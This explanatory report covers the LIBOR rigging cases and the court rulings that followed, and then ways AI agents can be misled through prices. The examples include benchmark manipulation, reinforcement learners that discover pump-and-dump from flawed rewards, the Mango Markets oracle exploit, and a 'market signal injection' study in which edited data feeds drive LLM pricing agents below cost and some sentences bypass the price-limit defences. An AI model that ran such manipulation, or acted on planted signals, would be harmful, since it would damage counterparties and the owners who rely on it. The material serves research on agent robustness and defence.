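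Treasury managers at Barclays then told the submitters not to put the bank's "head above the parapet", which meant staying within ten basis points of other banks. In late November the submitters thought 5.50% was the right figure for one length of loan. Their supervisor warned that this would put Barclays 20 basis points above "the pack", and the group settled on 5.30%. In December the senior dollar submitter complained that Barclays and the rest of the panel seemed to be contributing "patently false rates". The following April he told a manager that he would pay 2.98% to borrow but was going to submit 2.74%.

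Other people knew as well. One manager told the BBA that Barclays was "dirty-clean, rather than clean-clean", and the BBA's representative answered that "no one's clean-clean". The CFTC attributed the original instruction to members of senior management. The FSA, whose notice is now listed under its successor, the FCA (2012), thought less senior managers had given the instructions in response to their superiors' worries, though it called the origin unclear.

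A bank with this motive cares about how its own published number compares with the others, not about the average. The CFTC found no evidence that Barclays lowered its crisis submissions to move the fixing. Barclays was usually among the highest submitters even after the instruction. If a bank lowers its submission but stays in the top quarter, the calculation still drops it and the fixing doesn't change. But if every bank on the panel submits ten basis points below its honest figure, the fixing falls by ten basis points despite the trimming. A panel of worried banks can therefore distort a rate badly without anyone intending to.

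Youle notes that addressing one motive for manipulation can make the other worse. If the BBA had kept submissions anonymous, banks would have had less reason to understate their borrowing costs to look financially stronger. But outsiders would also have found it harder to spot submissions that suited a bank's trading positions.

### What the submissions revealed

In the spring of 2008 Carrick Mollenkamp and Mark Whitehouse of the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring against those banks' default. The two should have moved together if default risk drove borrowing costs, but they didn't. Youle points out that LIBOR also fell below the rate that dealers bid for dollar deposits outside the United States, although an asking price normally exceeds a bid. LIBOR was 6 to 12 basis points above that rate before August 2007, then 10 to 40 basis points below it until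 2011.

The first official reviews nevertheless found no manipulation. In March 2008 two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, Jacob Gyntelberg and Philip Wooldridge, concluded that the data did not support the idea that banks were shading submissions to profit from their positions. That October the International Monetary Fund judged that dollar LIBOR was still an accurate measure of a typical sound bank's borrowing costs. In a study published in 2012, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues tested for collusion by looking for prices that varied suspiciously little. They found some questionable patterns in the banks' submissions but no evidence that anyone had effectively manipulated the level of the rate. Another paper by the group, published in 2011, found highly irregular patterns in the digits of the submissions.

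These reviews relied heavily on comparisons between LIBOR and other market rates, which are unreliable in a crisis because the other markets are also in trouble. The comparisons are also too coarse to detect a trader's distortion of one basis point. Dennis Kuo and colleagues later compared LIBOR with banks' bids for loans from the Federal Reserve and with records of payments between banks. They found that LIBOR was 10 to 30 basis points too low just after the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008, and found no clear gap at other times.

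Youle and Connan Snider found a way to detect the traders' motive without any other market rate. They assumed that a bank with true borrowing cost c chooses its submission q to maximise its expected value of

v × L − (δ/2)(q − c)²,

where L is the fixing and v is the bank's stake in it. The second term is the expected cost of being caught, which grows with the size of the lie at a speed set by δ. Each submission that counts has a weight of one eighth, so the best choice is

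q = c + vG/(8δ),

where G is the probability that the submission will be among the eight that count. A bank that wants a low fixing has a negative v and submits less than its true cost. But once it reaches the fourth-lowest submission among the other fifteen banks, going lower only adds to the risk of detection, just as going from 5.32 to 5.20 gained nothing in the table. Manipulated submissions should therefore pile up at this cut-off, with few just below it.

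They looked for this pattern in three-month dollar submissions from January 2005 to January 2011. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each bank's submission from the whole panel's recent submissions. In the model, similar banks move together over time, but no bank follows whichever bank is fourth-lowest that day. The model predicted that 10.5% of submissions would be less than one basis point below the cut-off, but only 7.1% were. Between 2005 and mid-2007, the predicted share was 14.1% and the actual share was 6.7%. Many of the missing submissions were instead at the cut-off or just above it.

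Fear of bad publicity can't easily explain this, because it gives a bank reason to stay near the others but no reason to stop exactly at the fourth-lowest submission. Nearly every bank on the panel failed the test in the early years, so the practice was probably wider than the handful of traders in the published messages. But Youle found no stable group of banks pushing in the same direction, which counts against one large conspiracy. The test is weakened by the fact that the model learned what was normal from submissions that banks may already have manipulated. In the last period, from October 2009, the gap in the one-basis-point band disappeared, though it remained when Youle used bands of other widths.

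Traders' attempts to move LIBOR seem to have had little effect before the crisis. The submissions that counted typically lay within 3.4 basis points of one another, and a bank that went from the top of that range to the bottom would have moved the fixing by about an eighth of the range, or 0.4 basis points. In the months around Lehman's failure the range averaged 48 basis points, so the same change would have moved the fixing by about 6. Youle estimates that trading motives lowered LIBOR by eight basis points after late 2007, so US cities and other local governments would have lost $455 million on the $500 billion of swaps they held. The estimate separates trading motives from banks' worry about their image by assuming that each bank's worry stayed constant within a quarter, which is a strong assumption for the autumn of 2008.

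*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a study of submissions from 2001 to 2012, found evidence of both motives. The evidence was stronger for the banks that regulators later punished, and it disappeared for all banks after investigations began in 2010. This suggests the threat of punishment deters manipulation, although markets were also calmer by then and banks had less to hide.

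### Why it was so easy

LIBOR could be manipulated partly because it often had very few real loans behind it. Before the financial crisis, the Barclays submitters considered $250 million to $500 million a reasonable size for a dollar loan. During the crisis, reasonable loans were far smaller, and banks stopped lending to each other entirely for some lengths of loan. In March 2008 the senior submitter could not borrow for 12 months even at a rate well above the one he had submitted. Outsiders could not easily check a bank's submission because banks did not have to hand over records of their borrowing, and often there was no transaction to check it against.

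The people who made LIBOR submissions also had a stake in them. Until about the end of 2008, Barclays' submitters sat on a desk that had its own trading book and profit targets. They worked for the same bank as the swaps traders, who were sometimes on the other side of a client's contract. Barclays had no specific rules for deciding submissions and did not require submitters to record their reasons. A Barclays employee also sat on the BBA committees that ran LIBOR and reviewed which banks belonged on the panels.

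Finally, a false submission cost almost nothing and could pay a lot. A Barclays trader asked for a low one-month Euribor in September 2006 because he had "50bn fixing", meaning contracts on €50 billion whose rate would be set by that day's Euribor. One basis point on that sum for a month is worth about €417,000. A bank could submit a false rate without lending or borrowing at it, whereas the reseller that wanted to move a GPU price index would have had to rent out its chips at the false price for an hour.

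Traders with large enough positions could still influence a rate based on real transactions. On a few occasions, the Euribor submitters planned to support a high submission by paying higher rates for cash in the market that morning. They evidently thought this would be worth the cost.

### Was a convenient rate a false answer?

In June 2012 the CFTC (2012) ordered Barclays to pay $200 million. The bank also paid $160 million under an agreement with the US Justice Department and £59.5 million to the FSA, the largest fine the FSA had ever imposed, as Investment Executive reported. By 2014 regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the Netherlands had fined Barclays, UBS, Royal Bank of Scotland and Rabobank billions of dollars in total.

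Most of the criminal cases against individuals failed. In the United States, an appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Rabobank traders in 2017 because prosecutors had relied on evidence tainted by testimony that British regulators had compelled. In January 2022 the same court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank employees, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, because prosecutors had not proved that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. This issue was central to every LIBOR case, since a bank's submission was supposed to be a rate at which it could borrow. US courts then vacated other convictions, and prosecutors dropped charges.

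That ruling also reopened the British cases. The UK's Serious Fraud Office had prosecuted 20 bankers, of whom 11 were acquitted and nine convicted, two of them after pleading guilty. Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo of Barclays received four years for manipulating Euribor. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent both cases back to the Court of Appeal. According to Jenner & Block's *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*, it did so because the court might prefer the American reading of LIBOR. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions, and the two men appealed to the Supreme Court.

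Hayes admitted that when a bank had a range of possible borrowing rates, he had pressed submitters to choose one that suited his trading. He denied asking for any rate that the submitters did not believe. At his trial, the judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission could not be genuine or honest if the bank's or a trader's commercial advantage had played any part in it. Hayes agreed that it had, so the jury had almost nothing left to decide.

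On 23 July 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). The justices reasoned that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, especially when given to two or more decimal places, and that a submitter usually had to choose from a range of defensible figures. A submission was false only if it did not express the submitter's real opinion. Whether it did was a question of fact for the jury, which could treat a trading motive as a sign of dishonesty but did not have to. The justices added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

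Suppose the submitter for the bank at 5.40 honestly believes the bank could borrow at any rate from 5.38 to 5.41. If the submitter chooses 5.38 because a trader asked for a low rate, the answer may still be honest by the Supreme Court's test, and the bank gains $1.25 million. An answer of 5.20 would be false. The CFTC took a stricter view in its 2012 settlement with Barclays, which did not depend on the British criminal courts. The agency held that a bank's trading positions were never a legitimate factor in a submission.

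On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions of Colin Bermingham, Jonathan Mathew, Jay Merchant, Philippe Moryoussef and Alex Pabon, who had all worked for Barclays. The review commission (CCRC, 2026) had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. The Serious Fraud Office did not oppose the appeals and had already decided against retrying Hayes and Palombo, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, who had pleaded guilty. He argued that he had done so on the wrong legal basis, according to Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026), and the judges said they would give their reasons later. By mid-October, the courts had overturned eight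 of the nine British convictions.

In the Barclays messages, the submissions that traders asked for aren't always the hardest to defend under the Supreme Court's test. In March 2007 a submitter who had agreed to a request for a high rate submitted 5.345 when the consensus was 5.34, and he could plausibly have defended the difference of half a basis point as his opinion. The submission of 2.74 in April 2008 would be much harder to defend, because the submitter had just said he was prepared to pay 2.98.

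## How can agents be misled through prices?

Unlike LIBOR submissions, most prices that AI agents use come from real trades or from offers that somebody could accept, so faking them usually costs money. A manipulator can still mislead an agent through a price in three ways. One is to trade at a loss until the price moves, then recover the loss on a contract that settles against that price. Another is to find a price that is easy to move and a program that acts on it automatically, such as one that grants loans. The third is to change the text around an accurate price so that the agent misinterprets it.

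### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

Currency dealers used the first method on the WM/Reuters benchmark, the 4 pm London exchange rate. The administrator computes it from currency trades sampled around that time (Hernando-Veciana, 2026, *From Means to Medians*). Banks often promise a client the 4 pm rate before anyone knows what it will be. Suppose a fund wants €500 million at that rate. The bank buys the euros in the minutes before 4 pm at an average of $1.3503, and its buying pushes the benchmark up to $1.3508. It then sells the euros to the fund at $1.3508 and earns $250,000.

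A bank filling a client's order for euros has to buy them from somebody, so it can't avoid moving the exchange rate a little. But traders at rival banks also told one another about their clients' orders in private chat rooms and coordinated the timing of their trades to push the rate. US and UK regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019).

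Shearer and colleagues built a simulated market to find out who loses from this kind of manipulation. The market is a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers post prices at any time and a trade happens whenever two orders match. Eleven traders deal in one security, whose underlying value fluctuates around 100,000 points. Each trader enters the market about 50 times, gets a noisy estimate of the value, and offers to buy one unit for somewhat less than it thinks the unit is worth or sell one for somewhat more. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average of all trade prices weighted by trade size.

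Ten of the traders have no financial stake in the benchmark. The eleventh, the manipulator, has a contract that pays it 40 points for every point the benchmark rises or, in other runs, for every point it falls. No trader can hold more than 10 units of the security, so the manipulator's stake in the benchmark is four times the largest position it could take in the market. To push the benchmark up, it adds a fixed amount to every price it would otherwise offer. If it bought 10 units and paid 1,000 points more per unit than it thought the security was worth, it would lose 10,000 points. Raising the benchmark by 250 points, or a quarter of one percent, would recover that loss.

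The manipulator could add 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points. Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they tested. They varied how much the value moved and how well the traders could observe it, and in every setting they found a Nash equilibrium in which the manipulator added 2,500 points.

The manipulator lost money in the market but gained more on its benchmark contract. The ten other traders also gained, because the manipulator paid them too much or sold to them too cheaply. They therefore had no reason to avoid or report it. All these gains came from whoever held the other side of the benchmark contract, who took no part in the market.

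The losses exceed the gains. Suppose the manipulator loses 30 in the market, the other traders gain 20, and the contract transfers 100 from its counterparty to the manipulator. The manipulator is 70 better off, the other traders are 20 better off and the counterparty is 100 worse off. Together they are 10 worse off, because the false prices lead traders into positions they would not otherwise want. In the simulations, too, the total gains from trading fell when the manipulator was active.

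The study leaves out people who use the benchmark for other purposes, such as an owner checking an AI agent's purchases against it. It also covers only one benchmark formula and one simple manipulation strategy. A cleverer manipulator would probably do more damage for the same cost.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

The manipulator in that simulation followed a rule that the researchers wrote. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. As before, the manipulator did worse in the market and much better on its benchmark contract, while the other traders gained and outsiders with the opposite contract lost money.

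*The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* by Barr and colleagues discusses an experiment in which a program was rewarded for its total profit from both its trades and its contract, and learned to trade at a loss to move the benchmark. A developer could set that goal without thinking about manipulation, which is a problem for laws that depend on what a trader intended.

A program may not need a contract outside the market to profit from its own effect on the price. It can profit if large orders move the price less per unit than small ones. Studies of real markets have often found this pattern for individual trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used a model in which buying v units permanently raises the price by θv^0.1, where θ is a small constant, and selling v units lowers it by the same amount. Buying ten units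 at once then raises the price only 26% more than buying one.

Suppose a trader in this model buys one unit in each of ten rounds and sells all ten in the next. Each purchase raises the price by θ, so the units cost from 0 to 9θ above the starting price, or 45θ extra in total. The trader then sells all ten at 10θ above the starting price, which brings in 100θ more than the starting price would have, for a gain of 55θ. The model also charges a cost that grows with the square of each order. Here that cost would be 330θ, so the trader would lose money. If every order were a tenth of the size, the gain would be about 4.4θ and the cost 3.3θ, so the trade would be profitable.

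Tsaknaki and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner 500 practice runs of 21 rounds each. It saw only the time, the price and its own holdings, and it had to finish with nothing. It settled on buying for 20 rounds and selling everything in the last, the pattern known as pump and dump. They compared it with a trader that knew the correct form of the model but had to estimate the constants from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The outcome depended on volatility, meaning how much the price moves for reasons unrelated to the trader:

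| Volatility per round | Learner, 500 practice runs | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Estimates from 500 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | no clear profit | loss | loss |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | loss |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 | loss |

The amounts are average profits per run. The highest volatility is the realistic one, since it comes from Microsoft shares in April 2018. No method made a reliable profit at that level, including the two that used the true constants. So the experiment is evidence that a program can find this kind of manipulation in a market with low volatility, but not that the manipulation would be profitable in the market for a large company's shares.

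The reward in the main experiment is also a problem. Each round, it adds the price times the number of units bought, so it favours buying regardless of the effect on the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the learner's preference for buying first fits this formula, and when they reversed the sign, the learner sold first instead. Either order can be profitable in their model, but the learner may have been following a badly chosen reward more than learning how its trades moved the price. That would still be a warning for anyone who deploys such a program, since a flawed reward led to pump and dump.

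Programs can also exploit one another's predictable behavior. In a simulation Takanobu Mizuta published in 2020, a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated selection and variation, found a pump-and-dump strategy in a market that included trend followers. These traders buy because the price has been rising, so they help the manipulator raise the price and then buy what it sells.

### Mango Markets

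The second method needs much less money if few people trade the asset. Mango Markets was a platform where people could trade and borrow cryptocurrencies through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. It got its prices from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data to smart contracts. Customers could borrow against the value of their accounts at those prices, including profits they had not yet cashed in.

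In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took advantage of this:

1. He opened two accounts and had one sell the other futures contracts on more than 400 million MNGO, the platform's own token, at about four cents each. Whatever one account gained, the other would lose.
2. He bought MNGO on other exchanges whose prices fed the oracle. The token had few traders, so its price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour.
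3. For every cent that the price rose, the account that had bought the futures gained at least $4 million on paper. The other account lost the same amount.
4. He used the paper profit as collateral to borrow other people's cryptocurrency from the platform, and withdrew it.
5. The token's price collapsed after he stopped buying. The collateral was then worth far less than the loans, and he had no reason to repay them.

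Hernando-Veciana puts the cost of the manipulation at $10 million and the amount withdrawn at over $116 million. Eisenberg later returned part of the money. The losing futures account didn't hurt him because he could abandon it.

The oracle correctly reported the high price at which people had traded MNGO, and an auditor who recomputed it from the trades would have got the same answer. The mistake was to value hundreds of millions of tokens using a price at which somebody could sell only a few. An AI agent that approved loans against the latest quoted price would make the same mistake, however well it reasoned about everything else. To avoid it, the agent would have to ask how many tokens the borrower could sell at that price.

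Manipulators can also push a price down. Lending platforms usually let anyone trigger the sale of a borrower's collateral once its value falls below a threshold, so a manipulator can briefly lower the oracle's price and profit from the forced sale. Hernando-Veciana cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency transactions, that such platforms lost $403.2 million to 41 oracle attacks in 2022.

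These attackers face different costs from the currency dealers. They can sometimes take a flash loan, a loan repaid within the same blockchain transaction, so moving a price a long way may cost hardly more than moving it a little. Their main expense may then be the fixed cost of getting each transaction onto the blockchain in the right order, which can involve paying the people who decide that order. An administrator can raise the attacker's total cost by using more prices, and which average works best depends on the type of cost.

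### Was it a crime?

Prosecutors charged Eisenberg in January 2023, and a jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions.

The judge overturned two of Eisenberg's convictions because of where the trial took place. Prosecutors had to show that an essential part of the crime happened in the New York district where they brought the case. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that they pointed to a contractor in Manhattan whose staff had helped AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg bought MNGO, identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO because of the false price. The judge ruled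 that neither connection involved an essential part of what Eisenberg did.

The judge went further on the wire fraud charge and acquitted him, because the evidence did not support the jury's finding that he had made false representations to Mango Markets, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. A borrower might lie to a bank officer who asks what the collateral is worth, but the platform's software only read a price.

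Eisenberg had also argued that all his actions were lawful because the platform's code allowed them. The ruling does not establish this, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). What a platform's code permits can help decide whether someone acted fraudulently there, because it shapes what other users expect. But the judge did not treat the code as relevant to trades on other exchanges, which he assessed by their effect on the wider market. The venue ruling did not settle whether Eisenberg was guilty of manipulation, so prosecutors could still consider a new trial on the two commodities charges.

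### Moving the odds in a prediction market

An agent can use a prediction market to judge how likely an event is. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and trades at 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Someone might benefit from manipulating such a price even if no contract settles against it, because the false odds could influence voters, journalists or programs that read them.

Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms that limited each person to a few thousand dollars, but newer platforms accept far larger bets. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and pushed up Trump's odds for a while. The trader may simply have expected Trump to win, but a manipulator with the same money could have had the same effect.

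Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a rich bettor with a fixed, mistaken belief. To cause a meaningful error, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or about 67 times the budget of an average bettor.

They also derived a formula for the error. Let p be the true probability, w the whale's belief, r its share of the money and m the market price. If each bettor's demand is proportional to its money and to the gap between its belief and the price, then the price settles where buying and selling balance:

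(1 − r)(p − m) + r(w − m) = 0, which gives m − p = r(w − p).

In the simulation, the true probability started at 0.5 and the whale believed it was 0.6. With 40% of the money, the whale would move the price by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or four cents. The formula has no threshold, so 40% is probably just where the error became large enough to distinguish from noise. A whale that bet as though the probability were 0.9 could move the price by the same four cents with only 10% of the money. Manipulators don't have to believe their own bets, so a market can be vulnerable even if no trader holds 40% of the money.

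The other bettors corrected the price quickly because each received a fairly accurate signal of the true probability in every round. Well-informed bettors made money from the whale's mistake. Bettors who were slow to update their beliefs, or who copied the market price, made the error last longer. Moderate copying made little difference when the whale had 30% of the money, but when everyone relied entirely on the price, it recovered slowly and swung back and forth. An AI agent that takes the market's odds as its own estimate behaves like the bettors who relied entirely on the price.

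Real prediction markets seem to correct themselves more slowly than the simulated one. In a field experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets that randomly raised or lowered prices in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. The bets carried no information, so other bettors had good reason to trade against them, but often they probably didn't notice or had no better estimate of their own. An agent can't assume that a price is reliable just because it has held for a few weeks.

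### Changing how a price looks

The third method requires no trading. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested whether a company could disrupt a rival's pricing agent by changing how market information is presented to the agent. The attacker can only edit the market report the agent reads, perhaps because the attacker supplies the data feed or the commentary. It can't see the agent's instructions or alter the model. Lee and Park do not claim that any company does this today.

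They simulated a duopoly, a market with two sellers. In each of 300 rounds, a language model sets the price for each firm after reading a report of recent prices and its own profits. Each unit costs $1.00 to make, and customers buy more from the cheaper firm. Lee and Park edited the report in three ways:

- They changed the format of the numbers, for example by writing "147 cents" instead of "1.47" or by spelling the price out in words.
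- They changed the order in which the firms appeared.
- They added a sentence of commentary, such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

The edits contain no instructions, so they differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. A defence that teaches models to ignore instructions in data would therefore not apply to these edits.

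Lee and Park measured the outcome with an index of the two firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the average profit, πN the profit when both firms charge the Nash equilibrium price, and πM the profit when they charge the price that is best for them jointly. With these costs and customers, the first price is about $1.47 and the second about $1.92. The index is 0 at the first price and 1 at the second. It would be about −1.95 if the firms made no profit at all, so anything lower means that they are losing money.

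Adding the sentence about stagnating demand lowered the index for Gemma-9B, a small Google model, from −0.151 to −3.838. The simulation did not allow prices below 50 cents, and the index would have been about −4.1 if both firms had charged that minimum. The agents were therefore selling at a little over half the production cost.

The table shows the average index for seven models. The last two columns are for the defences described below.

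| Model | No edit | "Stagnating" sentence | Sentence, with text cleaning | Sentence, with price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

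The two GPT models cut their prices roughly to cost but did not go far below it. Bigger models were not reliably safer. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the sentence moved the index by 0.72 at 7 billion parameters, 1.39 at 14 billion, 0.45 at 32 billion and 0.35 at 72 billion. It still moved the index by 1.88 for Llama-70B, compared with 2.76 for Llama-8B.

Most of the twelve models in the study are small or old. All but one came out in 2024, and the exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, was affected least of the three commercial models. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much the sentence would affect a leading model of late 2026.

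Weak demand is a sensible reason to cut prices, but cutting them was a mistake here because the agents' instructions already described demand, which never changed. To check that the sentence's meaning mattered and not just the extra text, Lee and Park inserted neutral sentences in the same place for three of the models. None of the nine comparisons between these and the unedited report showed a clear effect, while the stagnating sentence had a clear effect in all three models. But results with the unedited report were unstable. Llama-8B scored −1.19 in the main experiment and 0.79 in the control experiment, a gap larger than many of the attacks' effects.

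It is also unclear who would gain from planting that sentence. The index covers both firms, and the attacker's own agent, which sees an accurate report, lowers its price to compete. In the duopoly, the other firm's price moved by 83% to 99% as much as the target's. A seller would therefore hurt its own profits unless it could outlast its rival and raise prices afterwards, while a large buyer would benefit immediately. A seller would do better with an edit that raised prices, and some edits apparently did. On average, changing the number format raised Llama-8B's index by 1.28, and changing the order of the firms raised it by 0.99.

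### Two defences and their limits

Lee and Park first tried cleaning the text. Before the agent sees the report, a program deletes any line that begins "Market signal:", removes dollar signs and certain notes, and converts cents to dollars. This brought most of the models in the table close to their normal results or above them. It worked on the commentary because every planted sentence carried that label, which a real attacker could leave out. The program also doesn't convert prices written in words or restore the order of the firms. And it deletes true news along with false news, which would hurt an agent in a market where demand does change.

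The other defence limits the agent's decisions. The agent's instructions require a price that is at least the cost, within 15% of its last price and between $1.00 and $2.50, and a program enforces these limits if the model ignores them. This stopped the small models from selling far below cost, but profits stayed close to zero. An agent that starts at $1.47 and cuts its price by the full 15% each time reaches the $1.00 floor in three rounds. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was worse with the limits than with no defence. Lee and Park also wrote three sentences to get around the limits, and with two of them the index for Gemma-9B stayed near −1.8.

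They also looked for signs of the attack inside four of the small models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A linear classifier perfectly separated edited reports from unedited ones in all eleven cases they could test. That would help a company notice that something had changed in its data feed. However, the classifiers were tested only on the kinds of edit they had been trained on, and the experiment did not include honest commentary about a real fall in demand, so it can't show whether they would distinguish such commentary from a manipulated report.

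## What harm can a shared signal do when nobody tampers with it?

A published signal can do harm even when everyone supplying inputs is honest and the administrator makes no mistakes. The signal may carry no information, or agents may give it more weight than its accuracy deserves. Competing sellers can use it to keep prices high. If most of the agents run on similar models, they may all misjudge the same thing at once.

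### An honest price with nothing in it

A price is useful partly because it combines what many traders separately know. Galanis tested whether prices still do this when the traders are language models. In each of 1,772 prediction markets, three agents traded a contract that paid 1 if a company's quarterly profit would pass 1 million and 0 if not. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass 1 million, and each fact was as likely to be true as false. No agent knew all three, but together they always knew enough to determine the answer. They took turns trading with a program that raised the price when they bought and lowered it when they sold. To earn the most from its turn, an agent should trade until the price equals its own estimate of the probability that the contract will pay 1.

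In the easiest version, the contract pays if at least two of three facts are true, and each agent knows whether one of them is true. All three are true. The first agent knows its own fact is true, so the contract pays if at least one of the other two is. That has a probability of 3/4, so the agent moves the price to 0.75. The second agent can work out that the first agent's fact is true, because otherwise the price would be 0.25. Its own fact is also true, so it moves the price to 1.

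The hardest version is a variant of a well-known logic puzzle. The contract pays only if exactly two facts are true, and each agent knows the other two agents' facts but not its own. All three are again true, so the contract is worth nothing. Perfect reasoners would trade as follows:

1. The first agent sees two true facts. The contract pays only if its own fact is false, so it moves the price to 0.5. The others learn that it did not see two false facts, because it would then have moved the price to 0.
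2. The second agent also sees two true facts and leaves the price at 0.5.
3. The third agent works out its own fact from the price that didn't move. If that fact were false, the second agent would have known that exactly two were true and moved the price to 1. The third agent's fact must therefore be true, and it moves the price to 0.

In theory, rational traders reach the right price in every version. Across all versions, the median market of AI agents gave the true outcome a probability of 0.91. The figure was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in a hard version where the contract pays only if all three facts are true, and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest version.

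The averages were worse than the medians because some markets went badly wrong. In the hardest version, the average squared error reached 0.43, while a market that stayed at 0.5 would have scored 0.25. More than 19% of these markets ended almost certain of the wrong answer.

Neither public comments nor longer markets made a measurable difference, although the agents could have solved the problem by revealing what they knew in the comments. In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes. The starting price carried no information but still affected the result in the hardest version.

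Galanis ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where fewer markets were confidently wrong and more stayed near 0.5. That is still an improvement for anyone who reads the price, because 0.5 doesn't look like an answer. Stronger models released since then may solve the puzzle.

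People have similar trouble. In laboratory experiments, most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Real prediction markets can still be very accurate. Galanis cites a study in which prices on Kalshi, a US exchange, matched or beat professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth. But an agent outside the market can't tell from a price of 0.5 whether nobody knows the answer or the traders could find it by combining what they know and haven't yet done so.

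### Leaning too hard on the public number

Suppose many purchasing agents each have two estimates of the fair price of an hour of GPU time, one from a published index that they all see and one from the agent's own private survey of suppliers. Both contain random errors. Let a be the precision of the index and b the precision of a survey, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. An agent that wanted only to be accurate would put a weight of a/(a + b) on the index.

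Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out what changes when agents also want to be close to one another. Each agent puts a weight of 1 − r on being close to the true value and r on being close to the others. Its best choice is then

(1 − r) × (its estimate of the true value) + r × (its estimate of the average choice).

If everybody puts a weight of w on the index, the errors in the private surveys cancel out across the group and the average choice is w times the index plus 1 − w times the true value. An agent that expects this puts a total weight on the index of

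(1 − rw) × a/(a + b) + rw.

In equilibrium this must equal w, which gives

w = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

If the index and the surveys are equally precise (a = b = 1) and r is 0.5, the agents put a weight of 1/1.5 = 2/3 on the index, although a weight of 1/2 would give the most accurate estimates. If the index is 12 cents too high, their choices will be 8 cents too high on average instead of 6. Each agent is acting rationally, because it knows that the others have seen the index, so the index helps it predict their choices in a way that a private survey can't.

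Morris and Shin concluded that making public information more precise can leave everybody further from the truth. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, used the same model to show how rarely this happens. More precision does harm only if

a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, which it reaches when r = 3/4. So making the public information more precise can do harm only if the private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. If r is 1/2 or less, more precise public information never does harm. The table shows the worst case, with r = 3/4 and the precision of the surveys fixed at 1.

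| Precision of the index | Weight that accuracy calls for | Weight agents put on it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no index | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A very poor index is worse than none, but an index does no net harm once it is half as precise as the surveys. Svensson thought a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster, would easily meet this standard. Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply with the same title, wrote that Svensson's comment opened a debate about the size of the effect.

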